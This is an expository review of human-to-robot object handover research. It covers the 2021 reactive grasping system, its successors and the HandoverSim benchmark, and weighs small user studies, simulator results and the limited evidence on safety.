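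The new system had more difficulty when the person turned the object. In the second experiment, the person rotated the object by 45 degrees after the robot had started to move. Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, report that the fastest version, MPC-GoalSet, took about 5 seconds and succeeded 50% of the time, averaged over three objects. In the 2021 paper's test with turns of up to 45 degrees, the older system took 11.8 seconds and succeeded on every attempt. The tests were small and separate, but the difference suggests that MPC-GoalSet traded reliability for some of its speed.

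Smoothness was one of the main aims, but Yang and colleagues presented their jerk measurements only in a graph, without printing the values, so the size of any improvement is hard to state. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), which tested robots that collaborate with people, participants found jerky motion "very noticeable". The researchers then recorded ten handovers at each of several settings and found that jerk fell when the robot carried out more of each planned motion before planning again. That robot used a different kind of controller, but the finding suggests a trade-off in reactive handovers, since a robot that commits to a longer motion is slower to respond when the hand moves.

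### The comparison with four users

Four people then handed household objects from the 2021 tests to both the old and new systems. The average approach time fell from 10.1 to 7.5 seconds. The success rates were almost the same, at 75.7% and 74.3%, a gap that one or two missed grasps could explain.

Three of the four participants preferred the new system. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference "by a large margin", which is strong wording for a difference of two people. If the participants had chosen at random, at least three would have picked the new system 31% of the time. The new system's faster approach is consistent with the preferences and makes the result more believable, but a study of this size cannot show how most people would choose.

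The fourth participant disagreed with the majority, and the group split evenly over which robot moved more naturally. The straight-line cost may be part of the reason. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) cites later measurements showing that people's hands follow a curve when they pass an object, rather than the straight path that early models of human reaching assumed. A straight path may therefore be easy to predict but unlike the way a person would move.

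The comparison also tested the new system's changes to motion planning, grasp choice and use of contact together, so the participants' preferences cannot show which of these changes they liked.

### Oscillation

Yang and colleagues also described a failure in which the arm oscillated during the approach, which they acknowledged was unnerving for the person. Smooth control does not prevent this. If the best grasp keeps switching between two sides of an object, the controller will plan a smooth motion towards each in turn, and the person will see the gripper swing back and forth in front of their hand. Another possible cause is too light a penalty for moving too fast to stop in time, which made the arm oscillate around a fixed goal in STORM's tests.

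The 2021 method of carrying old grasps forward reduces changes of target but does not eliminate them. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Handover with Real-Time Robust Dynamic Grasp Trajectory Generation*, argued that it was ineffective when the object moved freely and did not guarantee that the grasps stayed equally good. They instead trained a network to follow one grasp over time. It compares the grasps in the current camera frame with those in the previous two frames and selects the one that stays closest to the same place on the object. A second step estimates where that grasp will be when the gripper arrives. In tests with 31 household items, their robot succeeded in 78% of handovers in which people kept moving and turning the object.

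## Later tests, criticism and influence

Most of the later tests and criticism concern the 2021 system. Its paper won the ICRA award for best paper in human-robot interaction, which is judged on technical merit, originality, likely impact, clarity and the quality of the talk, according to IEEE RAS's *IEEE ICRA Best Paper Award on Human-Robot Interaction*. In a comment published in IEEE RAS's *ICRA 2021 Award Recipients Honored*, the judges praised the "effective evaluation" with 26 household objects, although only ten of them were in the scored part of the user study. The judges also called the contribution "incremental", but their comment is only three sentences long and roughly worded, so they may not have meant this as criticism.

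They also suggested that the choice of grasp should consider a measure such as form closure. A grasp has form closure when the shape of the contacts stops the object from moving, even without friction. The 2021 system relied on GraspNet's score to judge grasps, and the manipulability model added in 2022 concerns the arm, not the grip. Form closure would be hard to achieve with two flat fingers, which hold most things by friction.

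The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, where Cakmak and Fox are professors, announced that the approach "places zero constraints on the user" as long as the robot can grasp the object. The tests don't support so strong a claim, because the robot waited for the object to be still before setting off, and large turns during the approach lowered its success rate. Cakmak was more careful in the same announcement, saying that people can pass a longer pair of scissors or a fuller plate without thinking about it, that robots lack this intuition, and that the work brought them closer to it.

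### A learned policy on the same perception system

A group that included Yang, Mousavian and Fox kept the 2021 system's method of finding the object but replaced its method of moving the arm. In *Goal-Auxiliary Actor-Critic for 6D Robotic Grasping with Point Clouds*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network called GA-DDPG that takes an object's point cloud and outputs the gripper's next small movement. The robot no longer has to pick a grasp and then plan a path to it, and it keeps correcting its motion until the fingers close, with no open-loop final move.

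The network was trained in simulation on about 1,500 objects. It learned partly by imitating a motion planner and partly by trial and error, with a reward only when it lifted the object. It was also trained to predict the gripper's final grasp pose at every step, which raised its success on a set of unfamiliar household objects from 71.0% to 88.2%. The training included no human hands or moving objects.

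In the handover tests, the researchers tried each of ten household objects once in each of five conditions. The robot took the object in 29 of 30 trials when it stayed still at the left, centre or right of the workspace, but in only ten of 20 when the person moved it from one side to the other after the robot had started. It did worst when the object moved to the left, away from the camera, where depth readings were noisier. Wang and colleagues also blamed the camera's rate of 15 frames a second. Closed-loop control of the arm is therefore of limited use when the camera data is late or inaccurate.

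In a study with six people from the lab, the network performed about as well as the 2021 system overall and better on the mug and the pen, two of the hardest objects in 2021. Several participants found the robot slow near the object, because it didn't close the gripper until GraspNet's evaluator gave its current pose a high enough score.

### HandoverSim

These systems are hard to compare because each study has its own participants, who hold and move objects differently. Chao and colleagues, with Paxton as second author, built HandoverSim to test every robot on exactly the same hand motions. The benchmark replays 1,000 recordings of people picking up an object and offering it to an imaginary partner. Ten people each handled 20 objects five times. Each recording lasts just under three seconds, after which the simulated hand stays still.

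The robot succeeds if it takes the object and brings it to a region close to its base. It fails if any part of the robot touches the hand, if it drops the object, or if it doesn't finish within 13 seconds. Each scene allows one try, and the default test has 144 scenes.

Chao and colleagues compared the 2021 system with GA-DDPG and with OMG Planner, which waits for the hand to stop, then plans one path to the object without accounting for the hand.

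| Method | Success | Touched the hand | Dropped the object | Ran out of time | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG Planner | 62.50% | 27.78% | 8.33% | 1.39% | 9.7 s |
| 2021 system | 64.58% | 17.36% | 11.81% | 6.25% | 4.9 s |
| GA-DDPG, waiting for the hand to stop | 50.00% | 4.86% | 19.44% | 25.69% | 7.3 s |
| GA-DDPG, moving from the start | 36.81% | 9.03% | 25.00% | 29.17% | 4.8 s |

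The 2021 system succeeded in only three more scenes than OMG Planner, 93 against 90, but it took half the time and touched the hand in 25 scenes instead of 40. The researchers attributed the fewer contacts to its approach from the front, since the hand is usually on the far side of the object. The system dropped more objects because it sped up and slowed down more sharply. GA-DDPG touched the hand least, partly because it often missed the object before getting near the fingers.

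The test covers only part of the 2021 system. The simulator supplied the exact positions of the hand and object, along with a list of ready-made grasps for each object. The test therefore did not use two of the system's main contributions, its methods for separating hand from object and for keeping grasps steady. The results mostly concern how the system chose among good grasps and moved towards them.

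The simulated person is also less helpful than a real one, because the hand never responds to the robot. Chao and colleagues called this assumption naive but argued that it fits people who are busy with something else and pass things "blindly". The physical transfer is simplified too. The object follows its recorded path until both gripper fingers have touched it for a tenth of a second, and then the hand lets go, so HandoverSim doesn't test how a robot handles a person who lets go late or pulls back.

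These differences may explain why the 2021 system touched the hand in about one in six benchmark scenes, even though the researchers reported no contact in the 2021 user study. Real participants could move their fingers out of the way. The real system also discarded grasps that would hit the hand. The benchmark bypassed grasp generation, so that filter may not have run.

### The match with real handovers

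A simulator is useful for choosing between systems only if the one that does better in simulation also does better with people. Chao and colleagues reported a positive correlation between the two, based on a comparison of two systems. With people, the 2021 system succeeded 82% of the time with an average approach time of 10.7 seconds, compared with 80% and 12.1 seconds for GA-DDPG. It also did better on both measures in simulation. But with only two systems, even a simulator unrelated to reality would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly on any one measure.

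The agreement on speed also depends on which version of GA-DDPG the researchers used. They chose the one that waits for the hand to stop, which took 6.9 seconds in the scenes they chose for this comparison, while the 2021 system took 4.8. The version that moves from the start took 4.4 seconds, so using it would have reversed the order.

The real-world figures also appear to come from two separate studies. The 82% and 10.7 seconds match the averages from the 2021 user study, and Wang and colleagues did not describe retesting the older system. Chao and colleagues also took its questionnaire scores from the 2021 paper. The 2021 system averaged 4.17 out of five on whether person and robot worked fluently as a team, and GA-DDPG averaged 3.83. Each study had six participants, so the totals differ by two points, which could easily come from two people each giving a score one point higher.

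### Criticism of hand-designed costs

In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023) argued that reactive handover systems were difficult to reproduce and to set up in new places because they depended on complex cost functions that experts had to design by hand. They cited the 2021 system's grasp selection as one example. Yang, Chao and Fox, who had helped build that system, also co-wrote this paper.

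The complaint is worth taking seriously, because anyone rebuilding the 2021 system from its paper would have to correct an apparent sign error in its grasp cost and would probably have to adjust the weights for a different arm or room. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem. GA-DDPG's handover system, which reused the 2021 system's perception, was not fully public, so they could not compare their robot with it directly.

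Zhang and colleagues instead borrowed from the 2021 tests. They moved or turned each object once after their robot started, and included the mug, pen and spoon because these had the lowest success rates in 2021. Their robot succeeded in 92.3% of attempts and took 5.1 seconds on average. They also repeated each combination until the robot had succeeded three times, as in 2021, so their success rate has the same upward bias as the 2021 rate.

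Christen and colleagues replaced the hand-designed costs with training in HandoverSim. Their network receives points from a camera on the gripper, each labelled as hand or object, and gives the gripper's next movement. Training has two stages:

1. The simulated person holds still before the robot moves. The network partly imitates a motion planner, using demonstrations from which the researchers had removed grasps that would hit the hand.
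2. The person and robot move at the same time. The planner cannot provide demonstrations for a moving hand, so a frozen copy of the network from the first stage acts as the teacher. This keeps the new network from losing what it has learned.

In the default scenes, with the robot waiting for the hand to stop, the trained network succeeded 75.23% of the time and touched the hand 9.26% of the time. Both figures are better than the 2021 system's, but each system had advantages in the comparison. The 2021 system had exact positions and ready-made grasps, while the network worked from a partial camera view, though the simulator labelled its points perfectly. The network had trained on 720 scenes with the same people and objects, whereas the 2021 system had no training on the benchmark.

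The researchers also tested their method with parts removed. When they left the hand's points out of the network's input, the robot touched the hand in 24.07% of scenes, so much of the improvement in safety depended on those points. The full method kept the standoff pose and the open-loop final move, much as in 2021. When they trained a network to make the whole approach without a standoff stage, success fell to 52.55% and the robot dropped the object in 36.80% of scenes. The division into two stages, which had seemed to be a concession to poor sensing near the hand, also helped a learned policy in simulation.

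Christen and colleagues' learned handover system still had trouble in a new environment. Its success rate fell from 75.23% to 44.21% when they ran the same scenes in a different physics simulator. Part of the drop came from a second network that decides when to grasp, and replacing that network with a fixed delay raised the success rate to 54.40%.

In tests on a real arm, the researchers used the perception method from the 2021 system and compared the new policy with GA-DDPG. Two people each presented ten objects in six prescribed poses. The new policy succeeded in 41 of 60 handovers with each person, while GA-DDPG succeeded in 21 with one and 33 with the other. GA-DDPG's success rate therefore differed by 20 percentage points between the two people, even though the objects and poses were the same. That is a large effect for a field in which user studies often have six participants or fewer,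 as the 2021 and 2022 studies did.

### Training on synthetic hands

HandoverSim's recordings cover only 20 objects, too few to represent everything a robot might be handed. Two lines of work replaced the recorded hand motions with generated ones. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (Christen, 2025) described using synthetic hand motions to train on 100 times as many objects. This improved success with unfamiliar objects in simulation, and users of a real robot could not tell a policy trained on synthetic motions from one trained on recordings.

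In *GenH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated a million scenes with 3,266 objects. The group, based mainly at Tsinghua University, shared no authors with the NVIDIA papers. GenH2R's simulated hands follow smooth random curves and can move and turn the object for eight seconds. They stop when the gripper gets close, which makes them slightly more cooperative than HandoverSim's.

The robot learns by imitating a planner that has access to the hand's future path. If the planner heads straight for where the hand will end up, it demonstrates movements that the network could not have chosen from the camera's view. A network trained on such demonstrations succeeded in under 1% of HandoverSim's default scenes. The researchers therefore had the planner plan only as far ahead as the hand's motion was predictable, and then plan again. They also trained the network to forecast where the object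 would go next.

With these changes, the robot succeeded in 86.57% of the default scenes when it waited for the hand to stop, and in 85.65% when it moved from the start. Both rates are much higher than the 2021 system's 64.58%, and the network achieved them from camera input. But HandoverSim's default test had become fairly easy, and the robot succeeded in only 41.43% of GenH2R's own synthetic test scenes, which have more varied objects and longer hand motions.

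The GenH2R researchers also found a flaw in an earlier result. Christen and colleagues had reported 68.75% success when the person and robot moved at the same time, but their code kept the robot still for the first 1.5 seconds. The recorded motions last less than three seconds, so the robot missed at least half of the hand's movement. When the GenH2R group tested the policy without the pause, success fell to 25.69%. They could find this discrepancy because the benchmark was shared, which is an advantage over separate user studies.

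The same group compared the two policies on a real robot with six people and five objects. When people moved gently, GenH2R's policy succeeded in 90.0% of handovers and Christen's in 56.7%. With longer, quicker movements, the rates were 70.0% and 33.3%. If each person handed over each object once, each percentage is based on 30 handovers, which is enough to make the difference convincing but too few to estimate its size precisely.

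### Learning from reconstructed scenes

More recent work still uses parts of the NVIDIA approach, though sometimes only to prepare training data. In *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) turn a few colour and depth images of a person holding an object into a 3D scene. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many soft, coloured blobs and can produce realistic pictures from new viewpoints.

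6-DOF GraspNet, the network at the centre of the 2021 system, then proposes grasps for the object in the scene. The program removes those too close to the hand and keeps the one with the highest score. It moves a virtual camera towards a standoff pose 30 cm from the grasp and saves images along the way, each paired with the movement that came next. A network trained on these pairs can guide a real gripper without any training on a real robot.

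During a handover, the trained network needs only an ordinary colour image and outlines of the hand and object. It should therefore work better on the dark surfaces that the 2021 system's depth camera failed on, although it still depends on accurate outlines. The robot also corrects its motion during the final approach from the standoff pose.

In a short companion paper, *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues tried the method with four people and six objects. They called its performance "robust and effective" but gave no success rate, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the corrected final approach made handovers more reliable.

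### Evidence on safety

HandoverSim counts a light brush against a knuckle and a hard pinch as the same failure. This is reasonable for comparing robots in simulation, but the risk to a person also depends on how hard the robot presses. None of the three NVIDIA system papers measures the force of contact on a person or reports a test against a robot safety standard such as ISO/TS 15066, which gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The 2022 contact detector registers only whether the gripper has touched something, not how hard.

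The evidence from people is limited. It consists of reports of pinched fingers in 2020 and a user study in 2021 in which the robot never touched a hand, which appears to have covered 78 grasp attempts. If the attempts were independent, a robot that touched the hand in nearly 4% of them, a high rate for a machine used every day, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 78 without contact.

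The 2021 system deliberately pushes into the object and relies on the person to adapt. Even if the gripper never touches a finger, the push reaches the hand through the object. Its effect could be quite different with a pair of scissors than with a pillow, or with a person whose grip is weak.
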